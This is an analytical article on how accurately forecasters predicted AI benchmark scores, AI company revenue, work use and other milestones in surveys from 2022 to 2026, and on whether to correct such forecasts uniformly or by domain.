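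The next questions will be resolved in 2030, and several concern AI's effects outside exams. The institute asked about labour-force participation in rich countries, the share of US output from software and information services, and US spending on computer research and development. If the same participants' forecasts prove too low for test scores and too high for the economic measures, that would be good evidence for correcting the two kinds of AI forecast separately. Recessions and ageing populations also affect the economic measures, however, so an inaccurate forecast wouldn't necessarily come from a mistake about AI.

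The climate questions will also come up again, including those on the cost of hydrogen, carbon capture and the share of electricity from solar and wind. The answers could show whether the participants overestimated how much these technologies would eventually improve or only how quickly.

Superforecasters also gave a 1% chance, and domain experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. If he does, the result will strongly favour the experts, who thought it nine times as likely. If he doesn't, the result will be only weak evidence for the superforecasters, who gave that outcome 99% to the experts' 91%. The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks, so misses on exam scores give little guidance on whose longer-term forecasts to trust.

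## The 2025 survey, in which revenue beat the forecasts

The superforecasters of 2022 expected slow growth in AI, and their forecasts of AI test scores were far too low. In a survey in the winter of 2024–25, a much more optimistic group forecast test scores, company revenue and public concern about AI. On average, their test score forecasts were nearly right, but revenue reached almost twice their forecast.

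### Who took part

AI Digest, a website that explains AI to the public, ran the survey with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports 421 respondents after filtering. The organisers advertised the survey on X, on AI Digest's mailing list and through their own networks, so most respondents probably followed AI closely.

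Epoch AI, a research group that analysed the survey results, found that 73% of respondents claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half of respondents expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and 90% expected them by 2040. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. General scepticism about AI is therefore unlikely to have caused any errors in their forecasts.

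### The errors as ratios

Respondents forecast the best score at the end of 2025 on five tests:

- RE-Bench, seven open-ended machine-learning problems, on which 1 is the score of an expert's reference solution.
- SWE-bench Verified, 500 software faults from real projects.
- Cybench, 40 tasks from professional hacking contests.
- OSWorld, a set of everyday computer chores.
- FrontierMath, the research-level mathematics problems.

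They also forecast the combined annualised revenue (the latest month's revenue times twelve) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The last numerical question was about the share of Americans who would tell the pollster Gallup that advancing technology was the country's most important problem. The table gives the median forecasts.

| Question | Starting value | Forecast | Outcome | Outcome ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
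| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.92 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.32 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.21 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.02 |
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 1.90 |
| Public concern | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 0.31 |

A ratio above 1 means the forecast was too low, and ratios allow errors in dollars to be compared with errors in percentages. The revenue forecast needed to be almost doubled. The five test ratios have a geometric mean of 1.09, so a forecaster using this record to correct test forecasts would raise each one by 9%. On the four tests scored in percentages, that would have reduced the average miss only from 10.1 points to 9.9, because the gains on Cybench and OSWorld barely outweigh the losses on the other two. The SWE-bench forecast, for example, would have risen from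 88% to 96%, although it was already too high.

The geometric mean of all seven ratios is 0.99, so a uniform rule would have barely changed the forecasts. Without the question about public concern, the mean is about 1.20, but raising every forecast by 20% would have been too much for three of the five tests and far too little for revenue.

The ratio for public concern is also sensitive to how the outcome is measured. Epoch AI notes that the outcome depends on which months one averages, and suspects that many respondents chose a round number. Ajeya Cotra, a forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, gives the December 2025 figure as 1% on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, which would make the forecast twice the outcome rather than three times. The forecast missed by at most 1.4 percentage points.

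Test scores cannot exceed 100%, so forecast errors look small as ratios. A forecast of 62%, for example, can be at most 1.6 times too low. The errors look larger when measured by the share of tasks left unsolved. Respondents expected 38% of Cybench to remain unsolved and only 18% did, a factor of 2.1, which is larger than the revenue miss. On SWE-bench, the unsolved share was 1.6 times the forecast. By either measure, the test forecasts missed in both directions.

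Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome, so forecasts of different quantities can be compared without choosing a scale. The ranges contained the outcome 87% of the time for RE-Bench and SWE-bench, 86% for OSWorld, 77% for FrontierMath and 70% for Cybench, but only 58% for revenue.

### Why the test forecasts missed in different directions

The Cybench forecast was too low partly because it started from an outdated score. Binksmith and colleagues told respondents that the best score was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1 model. Respondents expected a rise of 27 points, which from 45% would have given a forecast of 72% and halved the error. Many also thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because such scores would attract scrutiny. Neither mistake shows a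 general tendency to underestimate AI, so neither justifies raising forecasts for other tests.

The median forecast for FrontierMath came within a point of the outcome, but it combined two groups of forecasts with errors in opposite directions. While the survey was open, and before the forecast year began, OpenAI announced a model called o3 with a reported score of 24%. The median year-end forecast made before the announcement was lower than that score. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast made afterwards was about 10% too high. The two groups therefore needed opposite corrections on the same question.

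Forecasters had reasonable arguments for a SWE-bench score near 90%. Companies worked hard on that test, and scores on other tests had usually climbed quickly through the middle of the range. Epoch AI agreed with these arguments and couldn't explain the shortfall, but noted that all the models it had tried had together solved only 87% of the problems.

Two of the outcomes are uncertain. The RE-Bench score covers five of the seven tasks, and the strongest models may not have been tested. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, and Epoch AI raised the outcome from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis. At the lower figure, the OSWorld ratio is 1.11.

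Individual respondents differed from the median. Cotra's forecasts were too high on nearly every test except FrontierMath, which she had forecast a week before o3. Three AI Futures Project staff members who shared their forecasts did well on Cybench but worst on SWE-bench or RE-Bench, where their forecasts were too high (Lifland, 2026, *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*). An upward correction learned from the median would have made most of Cotra's test forecasts worse.

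Lifland, who resolved the survey's questions, also observed that accurate test forecasts would "naively" put AI on track for human-level machines in 2030, the respondents' median date. But respondents with later dates forecast the tests slightly better than those with dates of 2030 or earlier, though the difference was well within chance. A forecaster therefore can't use accuracy on the tests to decide which group's timeline to trust.

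### Three explanations for the revenue miss

One explanation is that the starting figure was out of date. The $4.7 billion combined a figure for OpenAI from August 2024 with later ones for Anthropic and xAI. By the end of 2024, Epoch AI estimates, OpenAI was at about $5.5 billion and Anthropic at $0.9 billion, or $6.4 billion together. The median forecast was 3.4 times the old figure, while revenue grew 4.75 times from the newer one, so the miss splits into two factors:

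$$\frac{30.4}{16}=\frac{6.4}{4.7}\times\frac{30.4/6.4}{16/4.7}\approx 1.36\times 1.40\approx 1.90.$$

The old baseline and the underestimated growth each account for about half of the error. In dollars, applying the same 3.4 multiple to the newer baseline gives $21.8 billion, which reduces the miss from $14.4 billion to $8.6 billion.

The old baseline explains at most half of the miss. AI Digest had labelled OpenAI's figure as August's, so a careful respondent would have allowed for about 16 months of growth. Growth of 3.4 times in 16 months is about 2.5 times a year, in the middle of the "2–3×" that many respondents gave as their reasoning. If most respondents thought this way, the old baseline explains none of the miss, and all of it comes from expecting too little growth. Epoch AI tripled the newer baseline to get its own estimate of $19.2 billion, which would remove about a fifth of the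 miss.

Respondents may also have forecast total revenue for 2025 instead of December's revenue times twelve, which is much larger for companies growing this fast. Cotra did misread the question this way, and the companies' total for the year came very close to her forecast of $17 billion. Lee, in *17 predictions for AI in 2026*, put OpenAI's expected share of that total at more than $13 billion. If other respondents made the same mistake, their median forecast of $16 billion was also close.

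The match is probably a coincidence. Of the 33 respondents who explained their forecasts, nine explicitly used annualised revenue, two clearly used full-year revenue, and 22 were too vague to classify. The misreading also changes little for anyone who multiplied the starting figure, because that figure was already annualised. Cotra concluded that she had done this, so her misunderstanding had not caused her error. The misreading explains little of the miss, though the 22 vague answers prevent a firm estimate of how much.

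The remaining explanation is growth. Respondents treated the three companies as one business growing two- to threefold a year, but their growth rates differed widely. Epoch AI later fitted trends of 3.4 times a year for OpenAI and 10 times for Anthropic. Applied to revenue at the end of 2024, those rates give $18.7 billion and $9 billion, a total of $27.7 billion, close to the outcome. Anthropic had about a seventh of the revenue at the end of 2024 but accounts for about a third of this total.

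Nobody had those fitted trends in December 2024, but the survey's background notes contained enough data for a better forecast than $16 billion. They listed OpenAI's revenue as $1.6 billion in December 2023 and $3.6 billion the following August, and Anthropic's as $100 million in September 2023 and a projected $1 billion by the end of 2024. Continuing each trend separately to December 2025 gives about $18.2 billion for OpenAI and $6.3 billion for Anthropic. Forecasting the sum, $24.5 billion, would have removed about three-fifths of the shortfall without any correction for past errors. The method is risky because two data points are weak evidence of a trend and growth that fast usually slows. Still, the respondents' written reasons show that many thought they were extrapolating the trend, when they had assumed much slower growth.

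### When a company decides the outcome

Four more questions were about whether OpenAI would report a higher risk level for its models under its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for measuring dangerous capabilities.

| Risk | Change asked about | Median probability | Outcome | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes | +0.40 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Yes | +0.70 |
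| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes | +0.35 |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | Void | None |

All three errors are positive, but this is weak evidence of bias, because the forecasts implied a 12% chance that all three events would happen if the questions were independent.

It is also unclear which belief a forecaster would be correcting. For the answer to be yes, a model has to reach the threshold, and OpenAI has to test for it, judge that the model has reached it and publish the result. A forecaster who thinks a model has a 60% chance of reaching the threshold, and that OpenAI has a 50% chance of reporting it if it does, will answer 30%. So will someone who is sure that OpenAI would report it but gives the model only a 30% chance. After a yes, both have an error of +0.7, but the first may need to change their view of OpenAI and the second their view of AI.

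On the chemical and biological question, respondents seem to have misjudged both OpenAI's reporting and the technology. Some expected OpenAI to understate its risks, but Epoch AI gives more weight to the misjudgment of the technology, because reluctance to report would have affected the other categories too. Many respondents argued that models would not invent truly new threats. That appears to be right, but the threshold also covered helping people with basic training make known threats, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's GPT-5.2 met that part.

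OpenAI could also change the categories that the questions covered. When it rewrote the framework in April 2025, it removed persuasion and redefined the chemical and biological category. The next month, Binksmith and colleagues expected to void the questions on those two categories. They had already resolved the other two questions as yes, because OpenAI had reported those levels before the change. The organisers later resolved the chemical and biological question as yes, so the largest error in the group depends on their judging the new category close enough to the old one. Averaging these errors with those on test scores would combine forecasts about models with forecasts about OpenAI's reporting and the organisers' rulings.

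### Raising test scores and lowering economic forecasts

Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as writing that models become more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. A forecaster who treated this as a rule would raise forecasts of test scores and lower forecasts of economic impact. Epoch AI thought the survey largely supported Patel, with revenue as a possible exception.

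The exception is serious for adjusting forecasts. Lowering the revenue forecast by a quarter would have given $12 billion, and actual revenue was 2.5 times that. Cotra's own forecasts were too high on tests and much too low on revenue, which she described as the reverse of the conventional wisdom. The revenue forecast in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, was also too low. Public concern fell short of the forecast, but an opinion poll doesn't measure economic impact.

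Revenue therefore needs a class of its own, separate from economy-wide measures such as productivity, which depend on what customers achieve with the AI they buy. The size of its correction is much less certain, because it would rest on one question in one year about three companies, two of which produced most of the result. Multiplying the next revenue forecast by 1.9 would be wrong even if respondents repeated their mistake exactly, because up to half of the error may have come from the old baseline. With a current baseline, the factor is 1.4 if respondents ignored the old baseline's age and higher if they allowed for it. A forecaster who has already replaced a guessed growth rate with each company's own trend should use a smaller factor.

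### The 2026 edition

The 2026 edition of the survey has no results yet. AI Digest and the AI Futures Project closed it to new forecasts on 25 January 2026, and its questions again cover test scores, revenue and public opinion. A Manifold betting market, *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, copies one of the survey's questions and settles on data as of 31 December.

One revenue forecast from January already looks too low. After seeing the 2025 result, Cotra predicted that the same three companies would reach $110 billion in annualised revenue in December 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than $300 billion. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $100 billion by July.

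In August, on Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra reviewed ten other forecasts she had made in January about which tasks AI systems would manage by the end of the year. She judged that progress was well ahead of her forecasts in mathematics, a bit ahead in games, and roughly on track in video and logistics. Overall, she thought AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. She didn't think she should mechanically raise her probabilities of more extreme events, such as the full automation of AI research. She had chosen the milestone tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

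## The expert panel of 2025 and 2026

Cotra reviewed one person's forecasts. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has collected forecasts about AI from several groups every month since June 2025. It is run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the 2022 tournament. By October 2026, five of the panel's questions had an outcome or an informative partial result. They cover test scores, the length of task that AI can complete, the use of AI at work and the revenue of AI companies. Results had exceeded the panel's forecast on four of the questions and nearly reached it on the fifth.

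### Who answers the questions

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three monthly surveys, which the institute calls waves. In all, 339 experts answered at least one: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. Sixty superforecasters and 1,400 members of the US public also took part.

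Experts who accept such an invitation may differ from those who decline. Of the respondents, 8% worked at a leading AI lab, compared with 18% of those invited. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many worry about AI, made up 28% of respondents and 14% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to match the invited group, and the main results hardly changed.

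Each wave has five or six questions. Some ask for the probability of an event, some for a single number, and some for the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of a quantity. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a wave, and the median superforecaster spent 90. The institute pays all participants and adds prizes for accuracy. It also plans to repeat old questions, which will show whether the same people correct their own errors, something Steinhardt's contest couldn't show.

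### The scenario question

One question in the first wave has no outcome until 2030. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, then predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each description in 2030 as the best match. The average expert's answer was 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, which the institute at first misreported as the chances of slow and rapid progress.

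In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic objected that even the slow scenario was ambitious. In that scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. A panelist who expected far less progress still had to choose the slow scenario. One of the LEAP researchers replied that "best matching" also covers slower outcomes, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened.

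The critic's other objection was that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. Suppose a panelist sees a 20% chance that 80% of the panel votes "rapid" and an 80% chance that 5% does. The average share is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 5% = 20%, but the most likely share is 5%, and the panelist could reasonably give either number. In December 2025 the institute accepted the point and reworded its report, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

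Even in 2030, the result will be a poll of opinions about AI. Each scenario also combines software with robots, so a panelist who underestimated progress in programming and overestimated progress in household robots could make opposite errors that cancel out in one vote. The scenario question therefore can't help in choosing between one uniform correction and several domain-specific ones.

### Five forecasts and their outcomes

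In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, scored his own forecasts and other people's. The table combines his figures with the institute's. LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) is a set of difficult programming problems, and the 80% time horizon is the length of task that a system completes 80% of the time.

| Question | Panel's median forecast | Todd's forecast | Outcome so far |
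|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, 2030 | Experts 75%, public 50% | 97% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), end of 2026 | Experts 14% | 23% | At least 33% |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 6 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Share of work hours assisted by AI, end of 2025 | About 4% in most forecasts | 12% by 2027 | 5.7% |
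| OpenAI and Anthropic's annualised revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $225 billion for leading AI companies | $100–120 billion by July or August 2026 |

#### FrontierMath

The experts' forecast for 2030 was already at least 19 points too low more than four years before its target date. Only 23% of the experts gave a median forecast of 90% or more. Todd's forecast of 32% for the end of 2026 was higher than most panelists' forecasts, but according to Epoch AI, the best score was already 40.7% at the end of 2025.

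The respondents to AI Digest's survey made their nearly exact forecast for the end of 2025 at least half a year before Todd made his. A correction learned from LEAP would have made their forecast much less accurate. The survey respondents and the LEAP panel answered nearly the same question about the same test, so the difference in their errors came from the forecasters, not the kind of question.

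#### LiveCodeBench Pro

In a wave that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert forecast a score on this test of 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025. A lower score later on another set won't reduce the result, so the question will resolve at 33% or more. Todd gives a higher figure, 53% by the end of 2025, but doesn't name the problem set. Both figures are well above every forecast for 2026 in the table.

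The 33% is less impressive than it looks, because the set has only 15 problems and GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts' 14% amounts to about two. A reader pointed out under the institute's post that the previous four best models had solved one problem each, three different problems in all. A model with an independent 20% chance of solving each problem would solve five or more about 16% of the time, and with four such models there is about an even chance that at least one would. Forecasters who predict a record on a small test should allow for this luck, and a forecast that was too low because of it is no reason to raise a forecast of, say, revenue.

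#### Time horizon

Panelists answered this question between 20 April and 11 May 2026. When the survey opened, the record measured by METR, a research group that tests AI systems, was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. That result exceeded the public's forecast for December before the survey had even closed. The experts' and superforecasters' forecasts were still above the new record, by 18 and 24 minutes respectively.

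An increase from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months is a doubling about every seven months. Todd's forecast of six hours required a doubling about every four months, and in October he thought the forecast was on track.

#### Use at work

The forecasts of AI use at work were too low, probably because panelists started from a figure that was too low, not because they underestimated growth. The institute told them that AI had assisted 2% of US work hours in November 2024. The researchers behind that estimate later revised it to a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues now use the midpoint, 4.1%.

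Panelists who forecast 4% for the end of 2025 expected use to double. If Todd's 5.7% comes from the same method as the revised estimate, use grew by only about 40%, and doubling the revised figure would have given 8.2%, which is too high. An upward correction learned from this question would therefore mostly correct for an outdated baseline, as with revenue in AI Digest's survey. The miss of 1.7 percentage points was also small compared with the experts' uncertainty, since their pooled distribution for 2025 had a standard deviation of 5.7 points, more than three times as large.

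#### Revenue

Estimates of the two companies' combined revenue differ, but all exceed $90 billion. Epoch AI's *An update on AI’s most important number* (2026) estimates it at $105 billion by August, close to Todd's figure for July. Axios (2026) reported about $120 billion in late July, using data from an investment research firm.

Epoch AI calculates that the companies' combined revenue tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025 and grew from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first seven or eight months of 2026. Superforecasters who started from $30 billion were in effect forecasting another tripling. Repeating the growth of 2025 would have given at least $120 billion, which already looks closer to the outcome. As in AI Digest's survey, many forecasters seem to have expected a slowdown that didn't happen.

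Todd thinks his forecast of $225 billion in revenue for December may prove too high. If revenue keeps growing at its early 2026 pace, it will reach between about $200 billion and $260 billion that month.

### Why the early results lean upward

Of the five questions, only the one on work hours had reached its date by October 2026. Todd could score the others early because a forecast of a record score or of growing revenue proves too low as soon as AI passes it, but nobody can know that it was too high until its date arrives.

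An early count of errors is misleading because a forecast that is too low can be proved wrong before its deadline. Suppose a panel makes 40 unbiased forecasts for the end of the year, 20 of them too low and 20 too high. If AI passes half of the 20 low ones by October, the record will show ten forecasts that were too low and none that were too high. LEAP asked at least 40 questions in its first eight waves, and the forecasts on those still open could prove too low or too high. The open questions include the share of inexperienced people among new hires at large technology companies in 2026, the value of AI companies per employee, and the share of US ride-hailing trips that driverless cars will provide in 2030.

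Early scoring can't explain all of the forecasts that were too low, since an unbiased panel would seldom see AI pass a forecast for 2030 in 2026. But because of early scoring, the October count of them overstates the panel's bias, so a forecaster should wait for the December results before using that count to set the size of a correction.

### Todd's ranking of forecasters

Todd looked at forecasts over the previous 18 months, from LEAP and elsewhere, and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress. He judged that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, and that AI experts had done better but had still expected progress to be too slow. He thought only the leaders of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and then only slightly. Todd isn't a neutral judge, since he had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030,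 but he also counts his own misses.

The ranking fits the AI results of the 2022 tournament better than it fits the newest LEAP results. The superforecasters' median forecast of the time horizon at the end of 2026 was slightly higher than the experts'. The median superforecaster expected AI to reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours in 2028, the median expert in 2030 and the median member of the public in 2037.

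Superforecasters may have been correcting their own forecasts. In the first wave, and again in April and May 2026, the institute asked respondents to rate how important a technology AI would be in 2040 on a ten-point scale, where credit cards rate 7 and electricity 8. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06 and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25. A correction based on the superforecasters' 2025 errors may therefore already be too large.

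By Todd's count, three of his five outcomes fell inside his intervals, and his forecasts for the other two, FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, were much too low. If his intervals ran from the 25th to the 75th percentile, as LEAP's usually do, a well-calibrated forecaster should expect about two misses in five, so the direction and size of the misses are more informative than their number.

### Two causes of the low forecasts

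Todd gives two reasons for his misses. One is that AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last. He often forecast about halfway between the old pace and the new one, and the new pace continued. Underestimating the general pace of progress would lower forecasts of mathematics, programming and task length alike, so this reason supports a single upward correction for all of them.

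His other reason concerns the scale of test scores. He had been reading gains in percentage points, as if a rise from 2% to 4% were the same size as one from 10% to 12%. When progress is steady, he now thinks, the equivalent of going from 2% to 4% is going from 10% to 20%. Scores can't keep doubling once they pass 50%, so a scale that works over the whole range is the log-odds,

$$L(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

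where $p$ is the share of problems solved. At low scores, doubling the score adds about the same amount to $L$ each time, and $L$ has no upper limit as $p$ approaches 100%.

The choice of scale matters a lot for FrontierMath. The best score rose from 2% in November 2024 to 40.7% in December 2025, so $L$ rose from −3.89 to −0.38, or about 0.27 a month. Nine more months at that pace would bring $L$ to about 2.06, a score of 89%. Extending the trend in percentage points instead gives 67%. The actual score in September 2026 was 94%. This is one test, chosen after its result was known, and SWE-bench scores in 2025 fell short of the forecasts. Still, extrapolating FrontierMath scores in $L$ recovers most of the shortfall without any adjustment for past errors.

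Revenue and time horizons have no ceiling, so a forecaster who made this mistake about scale needs a correction only for test scores. Todd's two reasons therefore support different rules, and he doesn't say how much of his error came from each. He says that he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were more accurate, so those forecasts may need almost no adjustment.

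### The Millennium Prize problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute named seven unsolved problems as the most important in mathematics and offered a prize for each. Mathematicians have solved one. Three sets of forecasts concern the chance that AI will solve another:

- In December 2024, a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences asked when AI would solve an unsolved problem of this kind. Todd reports a median answer of about 2054.
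- In LEAP's second wave, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave less than 30% and another quarter more than 81%. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public answered that wave between 18 August and 15 September 2025.
- Todd gave a 7% chance by December 2027.

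In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had solved one of the six remaining problems, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Todd thinks the claim is probably true, but mathematicians haven't formally validated the proof, and validation could take several years.

If the proof is right, the researchers' median was 28 years too late and Todd's forecast has a signed error of +0.93. If it is wrong, none of the forecasts has failed yet. Until mathematicians settle the question, a forecaster can enter the outcome as a probability instead of a 1 or a 0. A 50% chance that the proof stands would put Todd's expected error at about +0.43, ignoring the chance that AI solves another of the problems by the deadline. The size of any correction then depends on the forecaster's judgment of the proof and on whether the announcement date or the acceptance date counts. If the acceptance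 date counts, a 2026 proof that mathematicians accept in 2029 would miss the December 2027 deadline.

The three forecasts covered slightly different events. Helping substantially with a solution is easier than finding one alone, which may explain part of the gap between the LEAP experts' forecasts and the researchers'.

Todd's reasons for the low figure show a risk of class-specific adjustment. He hadn't expected FrontierMath scores to approach 100% so quickly. He also thought there might be a wide gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new mathematical ideas. In effect, he put tests and original research in different classes and expected slower progress in research. If the proof holds, separating the two made his forecast worse, and a forecaster who had applied the error from mathematics tests to research would have done better. OpenAI's claim in October to have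 solved hundreds of other open problems suggests the same, although it too comes from the company that built the system.

Some people did expect such a result, including Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who predicted it in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

### How large a shared correction could be

LEAP's early results tend to exceed the forecasts for test scores, use at work and revenue, whereas the errors in the Metaculus tournament cancelled out. These results are the best evidence so far for a uniform upward shift, even allowing for the old baseline in the question about work and the bias in early scoring.

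Forecasts that err in the same direction can still err by different amounts. The LiveCodeBench Pro result was at least 2.4 times the experts' forecast for 2026. Use at work was 1.4 times the forecast, and revenue had reached between 1.1 and 1.3 times the superforecasters' figure with several months left. The time horizon was still about 10% below the experts' forecast in May. Raising every forecast by 20% would have improved the forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro and use at work, and possibly the one for revenue, but it would have raised the LiveCodeBench Pro forecast only to 17%.

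Shifting dates works even less well. AI passed the experts' FrontierMath forecast for 2030 more than four years early. The same experts expected AI to assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030. Moving that forecast four years earlier would mean predicting 18% for 2026, more than three times the share measured at the end of 2025.

Most forecasters, including Todd, also expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and he judges that they were right. Shifting their forecasts four years earlier would have made this one worse, because it would have brought forward whatever effects they expected around 2030. But the forecast is too loose to rule out an upward shift of 20% or 30%, since "no large effect" would probably still have been true if AI's effect on the economy had been 50% larger than they expected.

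## AI 2027 and company leaders' forecasts, corrected by one speed factor

Most of LEAP's early results ran ahead of the panel's forecasts, but progress has been slower than forecast in a scenario from the AI Futures Project, which helped to run the 2025 survey. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI companies might automate their own research and build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by the end of 2027. Two of its authors have since graded its many dated numerical predictions with a single figure, the speed of real progress as a share of the scenario's speed, and used it to redate the scenario. This is the clearest case of a uniform adjustment in AI forecasting, and it moves every forecast toward slower progress.

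### How to compute a pace multiplier

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, call the figure a "pace of progress" multiplier. A multiplier of 1 means AI is keeping up with the scenario, and 0.5 means it is progressing half as fast. Their data ran to the end of 2025.

A natural way to compute it for one metric is to ask how far into the scenario reality has got. Suppose the scenario starts at time $t_0$, and at time $t$ the metric reaches a value that it has in the scenario at time $s$. Then

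$$m=\frac{s-t_0}{t-t_0}.$$

OpenAI's valuation, for example, was $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, AI companies reach $500 billion in June 2025, but OpenAI reached it in October. Two months of progress in the scenario therefore took six months, which gives a multiplier of 0.33. Over such a short period, the exact days matter. Counting from 3 April, the multiplier ranges from 0.28 (using 1 June and 31 October) to 0.49 (using 30 June and 1 October). The authors' own grade for valuation was 0.44.

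A multiplier has no units, so a forecaster can average multipliers for dollars, percentages and hours. To redate a milestone, the forecaster divides the time between the scenario's publication and the milestone by the multiplier. In the scenario, AI fully automates coding around the start of 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year, 21 and 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, the milestones come about 32 and 51 months after publication, in December 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo give the same range.

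### How 15 predictions became 65%

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded 15 numerical predictions, seven of them about computing power, which had grown mostly on pace. Across all 15, the mean is 75% and the median is 84%. Averaging within each category and then across the categories gives between 58% and 66%. They preferred the category method because they consider computing power less central to the pace of AI progress than what AI can do with it, and they reported "roughly 65%".

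If the seven computing-power predictions had run exactly on pace, the other eight would have had to average about 53% to produce the overall mean of 75%. That mean would then be too low for computing power and too high for almost everything else. The choice of average also changes the forecast date for full coding automation, which would be April 2028 at 58% and May 2027 at 84%. The Metaculus tournament had the same problem, since its overall error depended on how many questions of each kind the organisers had written.

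The figure rose to about 75% in a July 2026 note and to 70–90% in August. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain that they had also dropped the predictions about test scores in mid-2025 and computing power in late 2025. It makes sense to drop predictions whose dates have passed, but one of these was among the slowest on the list, so part of the increase may come from the new list and not from faster progress.

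AI 2027's biggest miss in August was public attention to AI, because the poll chosen to measure it showed no increase. In the discussion under the update, one author conceded that they perhaps should have left this measure out, since public attention doesn't affect how fast AI improves. Leaving it out would have raised the estimated pace and brought the forecast dates forward.

### The metrics behind the average

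The table shows when the scenario would reach full coding automation if each metric's multiplier were the right one. The revenue figure is calculated from replies on the blog Second Thoughts, where the authors said that revenue and valuation averaged 80% and that valuation alone was at 44%, which puts revenue at about 116%.

| Metric | Pace in February 2026 | Full coding automation at that pace |
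|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.16 | October 2026 |
| Time horizon, intended curve | 1.04 | December 2026 |
| Time horizon, published curve | 0.66 | November 2027 |
| Valuation | 0.44 | March 2029 |
| AI's speed-up of research | 0.17 | July 2035 |

AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best result was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13, or 19% of the predicted gain. At the end of the year, the best score was still below 85% and below the 2025 survey's forecast.

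AI 2027 had two forecast curves for the 80% time horizon on coding tasks. One came from the graph published with the scenario, which contained an error, and the other was a central curve from the AI 2027 forecasting model. AI progressed at 0.66 times the pace of the first curve and 1.04 times the pace of the second. Progress was therefore either about a third slower than forecast or slightly faster, depending on which curve counts as the forecast.

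The intended curve also gets steeper, which a constant multiplier can't account for. It reaches about three working weeks, or 120 hours, at the end of 2026. To get there from the 3.1 hours METR measured in May, the time horizon would have to double about every six weeks. Todd's forecast of six hours needs only about one doubling over the same period. So a grade of 1.04 at the end of 2025 is a poor guide to the grade a year later.

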